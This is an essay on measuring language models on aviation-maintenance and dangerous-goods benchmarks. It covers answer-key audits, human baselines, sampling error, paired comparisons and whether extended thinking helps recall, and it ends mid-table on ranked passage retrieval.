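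On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Some of that rise came from dropping questions, because the corrected test kept only 116 of the original 202. For this and three of the other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt. Dropping such questions can only raise its score, and the physicists would not have found questions where its answer matched a wrong key.

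### A review by independent experts

A review should therefore include questions that models were marked as getting right, as well as those they were marked as getting wrong. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a workable sample for tests in machine learning and finance. An expert solved a random 10% of the problems, plus a sample of those that at least one of the two strongest models had missed. Each problem took about 24 minutes. The random part is necessary because automatic signals miss some errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared several such signals and found that none caught every invalid question.

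For a maintenance benchmark, the review could run as follows:

1. The builder selects every question on which most of the strong models reject the key, plus a random sample of the rest.
2. Two licensed engineers answer these questions separately, with the manuals open. They do not see the key or the models' answers, and they note the paragraph that supports each answer.
3. The builder compares their answers with the key and measures how far the engineers agree with each other.
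4. A third engineer settles the disagreements by going back to the document, then confirms the key, corrects it, rewrites the question or removes it.
5. The builder rescores every model and publishes the changes with a new version number.

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when most answers are sound. Suppose two engineers each review 100 keyed answers. Both accept 84 and both reject 6, the first alone rejects 4, and the second alone rejects 6. They agree on 90%, but two people who rejected answers at random at the same rates would agree on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which Balepur and colleagues report for their question-checking tool, corrects for this:

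*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.90. The first engineer rejects 10% and the second 12%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804. Kappa is 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The engineers may be applying different standards, or the questions may be ambiguous. The builder should find out which before changing the key.

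At 24 minutes a question, reviewing Pre-Flight's 11 doubtful questions and 30 random ones would take two engineers about 16 hours each. Reviewing a 10% sample of CAMB's 7,969 multiple-choice questions would take them about 320 hours each. A random sample of 300 would still give a useful estimate of how many keys are wrong.

### Where the human score comes from

The 95% score for professionals on Pre-Flight comes from a quiz on an exhibition stand at the Airspace World conference in 2025. A small group of volunteers answered some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. Brooker and Hughes call the result informal and indicative, and it is weak evidence for comparing professionals with models that answered all 300 questions. The quiz may have used easier questions, and people who expect to do badly tend not to take part. Publishing the models' scores on the quiz questions alone would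 remove the doubt about difficulty.

Thomas and colleagues had far better records of human scores for DGEval, because people training on NCB Hazcheck's platform answer the same multiple-choice questions as the models. These trainees averaged 88.4% across all recorded attempts. Candidates can retake a test as often as they like, so the team kept only each person's first attempt at each part of the course, which lowered the average to 87.7%. The platform does not record scores below its 75% pass mark, so this average still leaves out everyone who failed.

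To estimate the missing scores, Thomas and colleagues used a truncated distribution. The idea is to find a complete curve whose upper part matches the recorded scores, and then to read the missing part off the same curve. The published figures allow a reader to retrace the calculation for every 100 recorded scores:

1. About 11.1 scores are exactly 100%. The team treated these as a separate group, because a smooth curve can't produce such a pile-up at one value.
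2. The other 88.9 lie between 75% and 100%. The team fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If *f* is the height of the curve and *F* is the area to the left of a point, the density of a recorded score *x* is *f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(0.75)). Dividing by the area above 0.75 allows for the fact that no lower score can appear in the data.
3. The best-fitting curve, with parameters 8.91 and 1.93, has a mean of 82.2% and about 23.4% of its area below the pass mark. The 88.9 recorded scores are then 76.6% of a group of 116.1, so about 27.2 scores are missing.
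4. The full group contains 116.1 scores with a mean of 82.2% and 11.1 scores of 100%. Their combined mean is 83.8%, the figure that Thomas and colleagues use as their human baseline.

The calculation assumes that failing scores follow the same curve as passing scores, which can't be tested with the recorded scores because they include only passes. The curve implies that the failing scores averaged about 66%. If the same number of candidates failed but averaged 50%, perhaps because they had skipped the course, the baseline would be about 80%. If only 10% failed, it would be about 86%.

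Retakes are another problem. The platform does not keep failing scores, so someone who failed and then passed appears to have passed at the first attempt. The calculation may therefore count the same person twice, once as a recorded pass and once as an estimated fail.

These doubts do not change which models beat the baseline. No configuration scored between 79.2% and 89.6% on this part of DGEval, so the same six configurations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are ahead whether the human figure is 80% or 88.4%. It is less clear what beating the baseline means. The candidates ranged from newcomers to experienced staff on refresher courses, and they took the test straight after seeing the material. The models' scores also give more weight to dangerous subjects, unlike the human average. Thomas and colleagues point out that a practitioner at work would consult the Code and should do considerably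 better than 83.8%.

A maintenance benchmark would need its own human baseline, since a licence exam's pass mark is only the lowest acceptable score. The builder could ask licensed engineers to answer the same questions as the models, with the same access to documents, and record every score, including failing ones.

### The sampling error of one score

Even with a perfect key, a different set of 300 questions would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the builder could have asked. The score estimates the model's accuracy on that larger set, and the score's standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value.

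For questions marked right or wrong, the formula follows in a few lines. Let *X* be 1 if the model answers a random question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the probability that it is correct. The mean of *X* is *p*. Because *X*² always equals *X*, its mean is also *p*, and the variance of *X* is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The total over *n* independent questions has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*², so

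standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy will contain the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. The table applies the formula to Pre-Flight and CAMB, treating each fault-tree answer as right or wrong.

| Test and model | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Flight, best model in 2026 | 300 | 82.7 | 2.2 | 78.4–87.0 |
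| Pre-Flight, best model in March 2025 | 300 | 74.7 | 2.5 | 69.7–79.6 |
| CAMB fault trees, best model | 50 | 58.0 | 7.0 | 44.3–71.7 |
| CAMB fault trees, second-best model | 50 | 50.0 | 7.1 | 36.1–63.9 |
| CAMB multiple choice, best model | 7,969 | 68.9 | 0.5 | 67.9–69.9 |

Sampling error alone can't explain the gap between the score of Pre-Flight's best model and 95%. The fault-tree scores are so uncertain that the best model might solve fewer than half of such problems or more than two-thirds. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. CAMB's multiple-choice bank is large enough to make sampling error negligible, but adding questions doesn't correct wrong answers in the key. If 3% of the keyed answers were wrong, the resulting bias could be several times the standard error.

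### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer different sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. When they answer the same questions, this formula ignores the correlation between their scores. Some questions will be easy for both models and others hard for both, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores but changes the gap much less.

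As an invented example, suppose model A answers 225 of 300 questions correctly (75%) and model B answers 240 (80%):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 215 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 50 |

Treated as separate samples, the scores give the 5-point gap a standard error of 3.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 11.7. B might be no better than A. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. Only 35 questions distinguish the models. If *b* and *c* are the numbers that only B and only A got right, the standard error is

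√((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²) / √*n*

With *b* = 25 and *c* = 10, this is about 2.0 points. The interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, so B is probably better. If the models had disagreed on 95 questions instead, 55 in B's favour and 40 in A's, the paired error would be 3.2 points and pairing would have barely reduced the error.

Readers can rarely do this calculation, because most builders publish total scores but not each model's answers to individual questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a gap is close to the standard error of a single score on many benchmarks. In Pre-Flight's results from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 224 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 220. By Wang's rule, this gap of 1.3 percentage points has a standard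 error of about 2.5, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance.

The rise from 74.7% to 82.7% by 2026 is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it amounts to only 24 more correct answers in roughly a year. If the earlier scores used the uncorrected answer key and the later score used the corrected one, two of those 24 may come from the correction.

For the fault trees, the totals alone are enough to rule out a firm conclusion about which of the top two models is better. The best model solved 29 and the second-best solved 25. In the most favourable case for the leader, it solved the same 25 and four more. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all four disagreements would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Even in this best case, a model would need a lead of at least six trees, or 12 points, to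 pass the test.

### Repeated runs and related questions

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The binomial formula already includes this variation when the model answers each question once. Measuring only the spread between repeated runs would leave out the error from the choice of questions.

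Running a benchmark several times and averaging the results for each question reduces the error from run-to-run variation. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. A second run then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Further runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions stay the same. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the error from the choice of questions.

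Averaging over runs helps most in paired comparisons. For a programming test of 164 questions, Wang calculates that the smallest gap an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect is about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Thomas and colleagues ran each DGEval configuration once and acknowledge that their scores do not capture run-to-run variation. They nevertheless attribute some small drops in score to "overthinking". When GPT-5.4 Mini moved from medium to high thinking, its score fell from 47.5% to 46.4% on the Dangerous Goods List and from 15.6% to 12.6% on naming sections of the Code. If we ignore the subject weights, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither drop is large enough to distinguish from chance.

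All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If several questions share a passage or a repair case, one mistake about it may cause a model to miss them all, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

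CAMB has the same problem in two of its tasks. Its matching pairs come in groups of four around one fault, and its 50 fault-tree samples may be steps from only about a dozen repairs. When questions come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With four steps per repair and a correlation of 0.5, the best model's standard error would rise from 7 points to 11, and the 95% interval for its score would run from about 36% to 80%. A builder should publish the number of separate repairs as well as the number of questions, and add new repairs before adding more steps from the old ones.

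## Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

Even when the answer key is right and the test is long, a score shows how many mistakes a model made but not why, which matters to anyone who wants to fix them. A model that lacks a fact needs the manual or more training on maintenance text. If a model has the facts but combines them badly, it needs to reason better, and may only need more time to think. Thinking mode did little to improve multiple-choice scores on CAMB, one of the benchmark's more surprising results, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to gaps in knowledge.

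### One wrong answer with two causes

Suppose an aircraft's computer powers the pitot heaters only while an engine is running, unless someone moves the heater switch from AUTO to ON. The crew report a heater caution. At the gate, with the engines off and the switch at AUTO, a technician finds the circuit breaker closed but no voltage at the heater's connector, and asks two models what to do next. The right answer is to move the switch to ON and measure again, because at AUTO there would be no voltage even if the wiring were intact. Both models advise repairing the wire between the breaker and the connector.

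The first model lacks the rule that the computer withholds power on the ground, but its advice is sensible given the information it has. The second model's written reasoning includes the correct rule and the fact that the engines are off, yet its answer is still that the wire is broken. A scoring program marks both answers wrong.

Telling both models the rule would distinguish them, since the first would probably correct itself and the second would not. More thinking is unlikely to give the first model a rule it never learned, but it gives the second a chance to notice that the rule explains the missing voltage.

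A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to that fact and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those that were not stored. Aircraft manuals circulate much less widely than Wikipedia, so the share of facts that models never stored is probably higher in maintenance.

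### CAMB with thinking on and off

Zhang and colleagues state in their summary that "knowledge deficiencies and conceptual ambiguities" keep thinking mode from clearly outperforming instant answers, but in their analysis they call this a conjecture. Their main evidence is that scores on nine subjects from CMMLU, a Chinese test of general knowledge, mostly rose with thinking on and with a higher limit on reasoning length. They infer that something about maintenance makes thinking less effective.

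The reported effect of thinking differs between the article's text and its tables. Users can switch thinking on or off in Qwen3-235B-A22B, which allows a fair comparison. In the text, the model scores 62.22% with thinking and 62.04% without, a gain of 0.18 points. In the tables, it scores 62.21% with thinking and 63.84% without, a loss of 1.63 points. The text also reports a gain of 1.21 points for Qwen3-32B, but the tables contain no thinking result for that model.

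Readers can resolve the first conflict with arithmetic. Each published percentage must correspond to a whole number of right answers, so readers can work out how many questions each aircraft set contains, such as 547 for A320 mechanical systems and 535 for the Hawker 800XP. The 12 sizes add up to 6,974, the number of questions in the aircraft part of the bank. With thinking turned off, the model answered 4,327 of these correctly, or 62.04%, so the text is correct and the table is wrong. The overall scores therefore leave out the 995 questions from open sources.

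The same check shows three more inflated totals in the table of non-thinking results. The largest error is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose score should be 57.36% rather than 60.55%. The totals for the thinking models match the sums of their parts.

The table below uses the corrected multiple-choice totals. Its last column compares two separate models from July 2025, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507.

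| Task | Qwen3-235B-A22B, off → on (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, off → on (%) | July 2025 pair, Instruct → Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 62.0 → 62.2 | 57.4 → 57.4 | 68.9 → 63.4 |
| Fault to manual entry | 69.2 → 79.4 | 41.6 → 78.2 | 62.9 → 49.3 |
| Passage to chapter | 87.4 → 90.1 | 78.3 → 87.0 | 94.9 → 92.8 |
| Written answers | 57.7 → 52.7 | 46.5 → 47.5 | 61.9 → 53.5 |
| Fault trees | 44 → 38 | 34 → 30 | 58 → 50 |

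So thinking made almost no difference to the multiple-choice totals of the two models that can switch it on or off, but it did change their scores on some subjects. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B-A22B did worse on all four sets about mechanical systems (by 2.4 points overall) and better on all four about avionics (by 2.1 points). It also gained 1.5 points on the Dornier and the three business jets. The smaller model lost 1.4 points on the mechanical sets and gained 1.7 on the Dornier and the jets, while its avionics score barely changed.

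Some of these shifts could be due to chance, since each has a standard error of about one point. But they don't support the idea that missing knowledge keeps thinking from helping. If it did, thinking should help least on the aircraft the models know least about, and these models scored lowest on the Dornier and the business jets. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for obscure subjects and 11.3 for popular ones.

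The matching task includes both the fault and the manual entry in the prompt, so it depends less on memory. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, thinking should help here, and it did help both models that allow thinking to be turned on or off. The smaller model's 37-point gain calls for some caution, because without thinking the model scored far below the 75% it would have got by always answering "no match". Thinking may mainly have made it less likely to declare a match. In the July 2025 pair, the score was 14 points lower with thinking.

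### The July 2025 models and the spread across aircraft

Instruct beat Thinking by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice questions, the largest apparent penalty for thinking in CAMB. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. Their April 2025 predecessor scored 62.0% without thinking and 62.2% with it. Instruct raised the score without thinking to 68.9%, while Thinking raised the score with thinking only to 63.4%. The gap therefore came from Instruct's larger improvement, and thinking need not have lowered the score.

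Most of the improvement is on common airliners. Instruct led Thinking by 7.2 points on the eight Boeing and Airbus sets but by only 0.9 on the three business jets. On A320 avionics, Instruct scored 81.4%, compared with 66.8% for the April model without thinking. Perhaps its training included more text about these aircraft, or even the examination questions. New A320 questions that have never been online would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that had memorised the old questions would lose its lead.

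Scores vary widely with the aircraft. The 13 models with complete results averaged 70.8% on A320 mechanical systems and 51.7% on the Hawker 800XP, where no model reached 60%. The A320 is far more common, so the models' training data probably contains more about it, but the Hawker questions could also be harder.

The ranking of models is more informative, because a hard set of questions should lower every model's score. Instruct scored 81.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 68.1% on the two A320 sets, but Claude led by 62.5% to 57.1% on the three business jets. A difference in general reasoning ability would not reverse between aircraft, but a difference in training data easily could. Knowledge of particular aircraft therefore seems to determine much of the multiple-choice score, as Zhang and colleagues believe, but this doesn't show that missing knowledge makes thinking ineffective.

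### Questions, settings and unfinished answers

The questions may require little reasoning. The sample item about the location of a DC power control component, for example, has no steps to work through. If much of the bank is like this and the CMMLU subjects contain more problems to solve, thinking would affect scores on the two tests differently even in a model with no special weakness in maintenance.

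The settings also changed with the mode. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. With thinking off, the temperature was 0.7, a tighter filter removed unlikely words, and a penalty discouraged the model from reusing words. Zhang and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations, which is reasonable for comparing products as people use them. The penalty should matter little when the answer is one letter, but it could affect the written answers and the fault trees.

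The instructions also differed, since one was to answer directly and the other was to consider the question carefully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of such wording on reasoning models. Adding a cue to think step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. These gains are small, but larger than the 0.2 points that thinking added to Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on CAMB.

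Finally, some answers may have been cut off. Zhang and colleagues report that scores with thinking rose as they raised the length limit, which they take as a sign that more reasoning helps. But a model that reaches the limit before choosing a letter presumably gets no marks, so scores could also have risen because more answers were finished. Publishing the share of unfinished answers at each limit would show which explanation is right.

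### Thinking as an aid to memory

Recent experiments on factual questions indicate that thinking can help even with a question about where a part sits. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Qwen3-32B and two Gemini models simple factual questions with thinking on and off. Thinking improved recall in every case, and questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

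To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so extra computation alone helps. The content of the reasoning also helps. When they removed any statement of the answer from the reasoning and listed its facts in the prompt, the model recovered most of the benefit even with thinking off. A model asked about the DC power component might similarly reach the right bay by first recalling what else is installed there.

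Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that the model recalled while reasoning and found that its answer was more likely to be wrong when its reasoning included invented facts. A model that invents a panel number may then name the wrong bay and explain the choice convincingly.

More thinking also stops helping fairly soon. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions at several levels of effort, and for most of them longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. Turning thinking on at all did help GPT-5, whose accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, but Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 4.0% to 3.4%.

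Zhao and colleagues explain the ceiling with a result from information theory. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question, *M* the trained model and *R* the response it gives after any amount of thinking. Then

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Thinking can bring out what training left in the model but cannot add to it. If there are *m* equally likely answers and information is in bits, the chance of an error is at least

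1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

For a model with no information about a part that could be in any of 1,000 places, this gives an error rate of at least 90%. The result assumes that the fact is arbitrary, but a model may be able to work out a location from general design practice, such as keeping heavy electrical equipment in an equipment bay. Offering four answer options also lowers the bound to 50%.

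These findings suggest that thinking did little on CAMB partly because of the models chosen. Both models whose thinking could be turned on or off belong to the Qwen3 family, and Zhao and colleagues' two Qwen3 models gained nothing on simple facts either. Gekhman and colleagues found a large benefit for Qwen3-32B, but much of it appeared only when the model had many attempts at each question and needed only one right answer, whereas CAMB scores a single answer.

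### Thinking levels in DGEval

On specialised questions, newer models can gain much more from thinking. Thomas and colleagues ran DGEval in April and May 2026 with up to five thinking levels per model. The table compares results on DGEval's multiple-choice questions and its look-up items from the Dangerous Goods List.

| Model and change in thinking | Multiple choice (%) | Look-up (%) | Cost per 1,000 questions ($) |
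|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none → low | 71.9 → 90.1 | 69.2 → 81.2 | 0.92 → 11.41 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none → low | 53.6 → 71.0 | 32.2 → 43.7 | 0.14 → 1.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none → low | 65.8 → 68.3 | 77.5 → 78.6 | 1.34 → 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none → max | 65.8 → 72.1 | 77.5 → 83.7 | 1.34 → 10.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none → low | 57.9 → 59.6 | 63.7 → 64.3 | 0.70 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B), off → on | 60.2 → 59.5 | 14.3 → 17.7 | – |

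A typical look-up item requires the official shipping name of UN0004, ammonium picrate. This name can't be deduced, and the models had no search tool in these runs. GPT-5.5 still gained 12 points on the look-up items, far more than sampling error would explain, so it must have stored many entries that it could not produce immediately. Some other items may have allowed a little deduction, since a substance's hazard class can suggest other entries in its row.

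The Claude models gained little at the low setting partly because settings with the same name are not comparable between developers. Their costs fell slightly when thinking went from none to low, which suggests that they hardly reasoned, while GPT-5.5's cost rose twelvefold. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about as much as GPT-5.5 at low and gained 6 points on each part, still well short of GPT-5.5's gains. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the average length of the reasoning next to each score.

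Thinking helped less when models had to name the section of the Code that contains an answer. GPT-5.5's score rose from 22.0% to 25.8% at the low setting and 30.5% at the high setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 10.6% without thinking to 7.5% at its maximum. Publishers sell the Code rather than posting it freely online, so the models may have little stored knowledge of its numbering to draw on, even when thinking is on.

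### Sorting questions into recall and reasoning

Another approach is to label the questions by type and compare failure rates. Brooker and Hughes classified 60.3% of the questions in Pre-Flight as requiring reasoning and the rest as direct recall. Across 31 models, the failure rate was 30.1% on reasoning questions and 25.9% on recall questions. They conclude that difficulty is concentrated in questions that need several steps.

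The difference is too small for that conclusion. There are about 181 reasoning questions and 119 recall questions, and their difficulty varies widely, from some that every model missed to many that few did. The gap is about 4 points, and a rough calculation from the published spread puts its standard error at 3.6, so another set of questions could easily reverse it. Brooker and Hughes corrected two errors in the answer key, both on questions about what a rule says. If both questions count as recall and the failure rates predate the correction, the errors raised the recall failure rate by more than a point, and the true gap is somewhat wider.

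A more basic limitation of labels is that they describe the question rather than the mistake. The heater problem would count as a reasoning question, but the first model got it wrong because it lacked a fact. A model can also get a recall question wrong because its reasoning led it away from the right answer.

### What mathematics and coding scores leave out

Models that excel at mathematics do not always do well on CAMB's multiple-choice questions, which suggests that reasoning is not the main obstacle in maintenance. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which its developers trained for long reasoning, scored 59.3%, below the 61.2% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a smaller and older model without a thinking mode. On the matching task, where the prompt contains the relevant text, DeepSeek-R1 came first and led Qwen by almost 10 points. A model's mathematics score may therefore help predict how well it uses a manual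 entry but be of very little help in predicting which aircraft it knows.

Some skill carries over between subjects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, gave a Qwen2.5 model further training on worked solutions, then tested it on a collection drawn from ten science benchmarks. Its score rose from 37.1% to 42.0% after training on mathematics alone, to 40.5% after training on other technical subjects, and to 42.8% after both. Results with a Llama model were similar. But the researchers had selected tasks that need several steps of reasoning, so the finding may not extend to questions about where a component is located.

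Even closely related tests can rank models differently. Li and colleagues found that two multiple-choice science benchmarks agreed closely with each other but much less with benchmarks that require written answers. Specialised tests also differ. On Pre-Flight, Llama 3.3 (70B) scored 74.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.7%, a difference within sampling error. On DGEval's multiple-choice questions, with thinking off, Claude scored 57.9% and Llama scored 36.3%. A general score is unlikely to predict both results.

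Thomas and colleagues write that general benchmarks do not reliably predict performance in specialised fields, but neither they, Zhang and colleagues, nor Brooker and Hughes calculate a correlation to support this. The calculation would need many more models than the 13 tested on CAMB. With 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, and the real uncertainty is larger because eight or more of the 13 results come from Qwen models. Someone could run 40 current models from different developers on the released questions and compare the scores with published results in mathematics and coding. They should calculate the correlation separately for each CAMB task, because general benchmarks may well predict performance on the matching task but not on the part-location questions, or the reverse.

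### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would vary thinking and knowledge independently. The same model would answer each question four times, once for each combination of thinking off or on and necessary facts withheld or supplied. For the heater problem, the supplied fact would be that the computer withholds power while the engines are off and the switch is at AUTO. The model would still have to apply this rule to the missing voltage.

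The percentages in this table are invented. They show the pattern to expect from each cause of error.

| Main cause of errors | Withheld, off | Withheld, on | Supplied, off | Supplied, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts absent, reasoning easy | 40 | 42 | 85 | 87 |
| Facts stored but not recalled | 40 | 70 | 85 | 87 |
| Faulty reasoning | 40 | 65 | 44 | 70 |
| Facts absent and reasoning hard | 40 | 42 | 50 | 80 |
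| Wrong key or unclear question | 40 | 41 | 42 | 42 |

All five models score 40% in an ordinary closed-book test without thinking. The interaction, which is the gain from thinking with the facts supplied minus the gain with them withheld, helps tell the models apart. It is 30 − 2 = 28 points when the model lacks the facts and the reasoning is hard. This pattern must appear if Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, because thinking becomes useful once the model has the knowledge. When the model has stored the facts but doesn't recall them, the interaction is 2 − 30 = −28 points, because thinking adds little once the facts are supplied. The interaction is close to zero in the other three cases, which can be distinguished by the effect of the facts and the effect of thinking.

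Much of the method comes from two earlier experiments. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) interrupted small models partway through failed solutions to mathematics and science problems. They added either a prompt to double-check, relevant information that did not reveal the answer, or information from an unrelated problem. Where the model had been stuck, relevant information helped much more than the prompt to double-check, and unrelated information hardly helped. Models got stuck in this way more often in science than in mathematics.

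Lee and colleagues counted a model as stuck if none of eight continuations reached the right answer. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time, so this rule will count some models as stuck that could have succeeded. Testing models with and without thinking, and with and without supplied facts, in every combination, needs no such cut-off.

Li and colleagues gave models facts that another model had extracted from written reasoning, often that of DeepSeek-R1. With these facts, ordinary models beat reasoning-trained versions that lacked them by 10% or more. The reasoning-trained versions also improved when given the same facts. Missing knowledge was a major obstacle, but better reasoning still helped. Choosing which facts matter is part of solving a problem, so a list taken from a strong model's solution also passes on some of its reasoning. Someone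 building a maintenance benchmark could reduce this help by mixing in true but irrelevant facts about the same system.

For a maintenance version, a licensed engineer would write the facts for each question from the manual, and a second engineer would check that the facts do not state the answer. In the withheld condition, the model would receive unrelated facts of the same length, so that the prompts differ only in whether the facts are relevant. The experiment should use a single model whose thinking can be switched on and off, not a pair like the July 2025 models, and keep its other settings the same. The builder should exclude questions that ask only where a part is located, because the missing fact is the answer, and report them separately as a test of recall.

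The test needs a few hundred questions. If the four results on each question vary independently, the interaction has a standard error of at most 1/√*n*, or 5 points for 400 questions. That is precise enough to detect a 28-point interaction but not a 5-point one. With 50 questions, the size of CAMB's fault-tree set, the standard error could be as large as 14 points.

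## Answering from memory and answering from the manual

Part of a technician's job is finding the necessary facts in the manual, and a benchmark that supplies those facts doesn't test this skill. CAMB and DGEval mostly don't test it either. CAMB's multiple-choice and written questions are closed-book, and so is all of DGEval apart from a small trial of web search.

### The objection to closed-book tests

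A closed-book test rewards working from memory, which the rules forbid technicians to do. It can also penalise the best reply. A model asked where a DC power control component is would get no marks for answering "check the manual", although a supervisor would want an apprentice to say that.

The argument for closed-book tests is that a person who knows nothing can't use a manual. Searching one requires at least knowing what things are called. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, point out that one manufacturer may call a part a "washer" and another may call the same part a "spacer".

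Knowledge also helps readers notice when a passage is wrong. Flight Safety Foundation's *Misrigged Elevator-trim Cable Cited in Raytheon Beech 1900 Loss-of-control Accident* (2005) describes an airliner that crashed off Massachusetts in August 2003, killing both pilots. The aircraft was on its first flight after technicians had replaced a cable in the elevator trim system. The new cable ran the wrong way round its drum, which reversed the trim. The news outlet AIN (2008) reported that the maintenance manual's drawing of the drum was backward, although its written instructions were correct. The manual's chapter on the cable neither described the operational check for the trim system nor referred to the chapter that did.

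The accident supports both sides. The technicians had skipped steps in the manual, including one for guiding the new cable into place, and they said the drawing had not confused them. They might have avoided the mistake by following the text more closely. But someone who knew which way the trim tabs should move could have caught it on the ground, whatever the drawing showed.

Closed-book questions about how a system should behave are therefore easy to justify. Questions about torque values, part numbers and locations belong in an open-book test because they are much harder to justify closed-book.

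### Three abilities in an open-book answer

Suppose a technician asks what resistance a good pitot heater should have. A model that answers from documents needs three abilities:

- Finding the passage means getting from the technician's words to the task that gives the limits.
- Knowing which source governs means choosing the current revision, the version for this particular aircraft, and any later order that overrides the manual.
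- Using the passage correctly means reading the right row of the table, keeping the unit and repeating any caution.

After the Beech accident, the manufacturer issued temporary revisions, and the FAA ordered operators to adopt a new trim check and a corrected drawing. A model that then found the original page and followed it exactly would have used the wrong source. Two sources can also be valid at once. Thomas and colleagues explain that consecutive editions of the dangerous-goods code overlap for a year, so Amendments 42-24 and 43-26 will both be valid during 2027.

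If a right answer requires all three abilities, their success rates multiply. A hypothetical model that finds the passage 93% of the time, then picks the governing version 90% of the time and uses it correctly 95% of the time would be right in about 80% of cases (0.93 × 0.90 × 0.95). A buyer who sees only the 80% can't tell whether to look for a better search tool or a better language model.

### Scoring a ranked list of passages

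Search tools return a list, and a useful passage is worth more near the top. The usual measure is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each passage has a relevance score, rel, and the measure divides it by a number that grows with its rank *i*:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to 10

nDCG@10 is this total divided by the highest total that any order could achieve, so a perfect list scores 1. The invented example below is for the query "captain's pitot heater inoperative". Three passages in the collection are relevant, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The five results not shown score 0.

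| Rank | Passage returned | Relevance | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault isolation, first officer's heater | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
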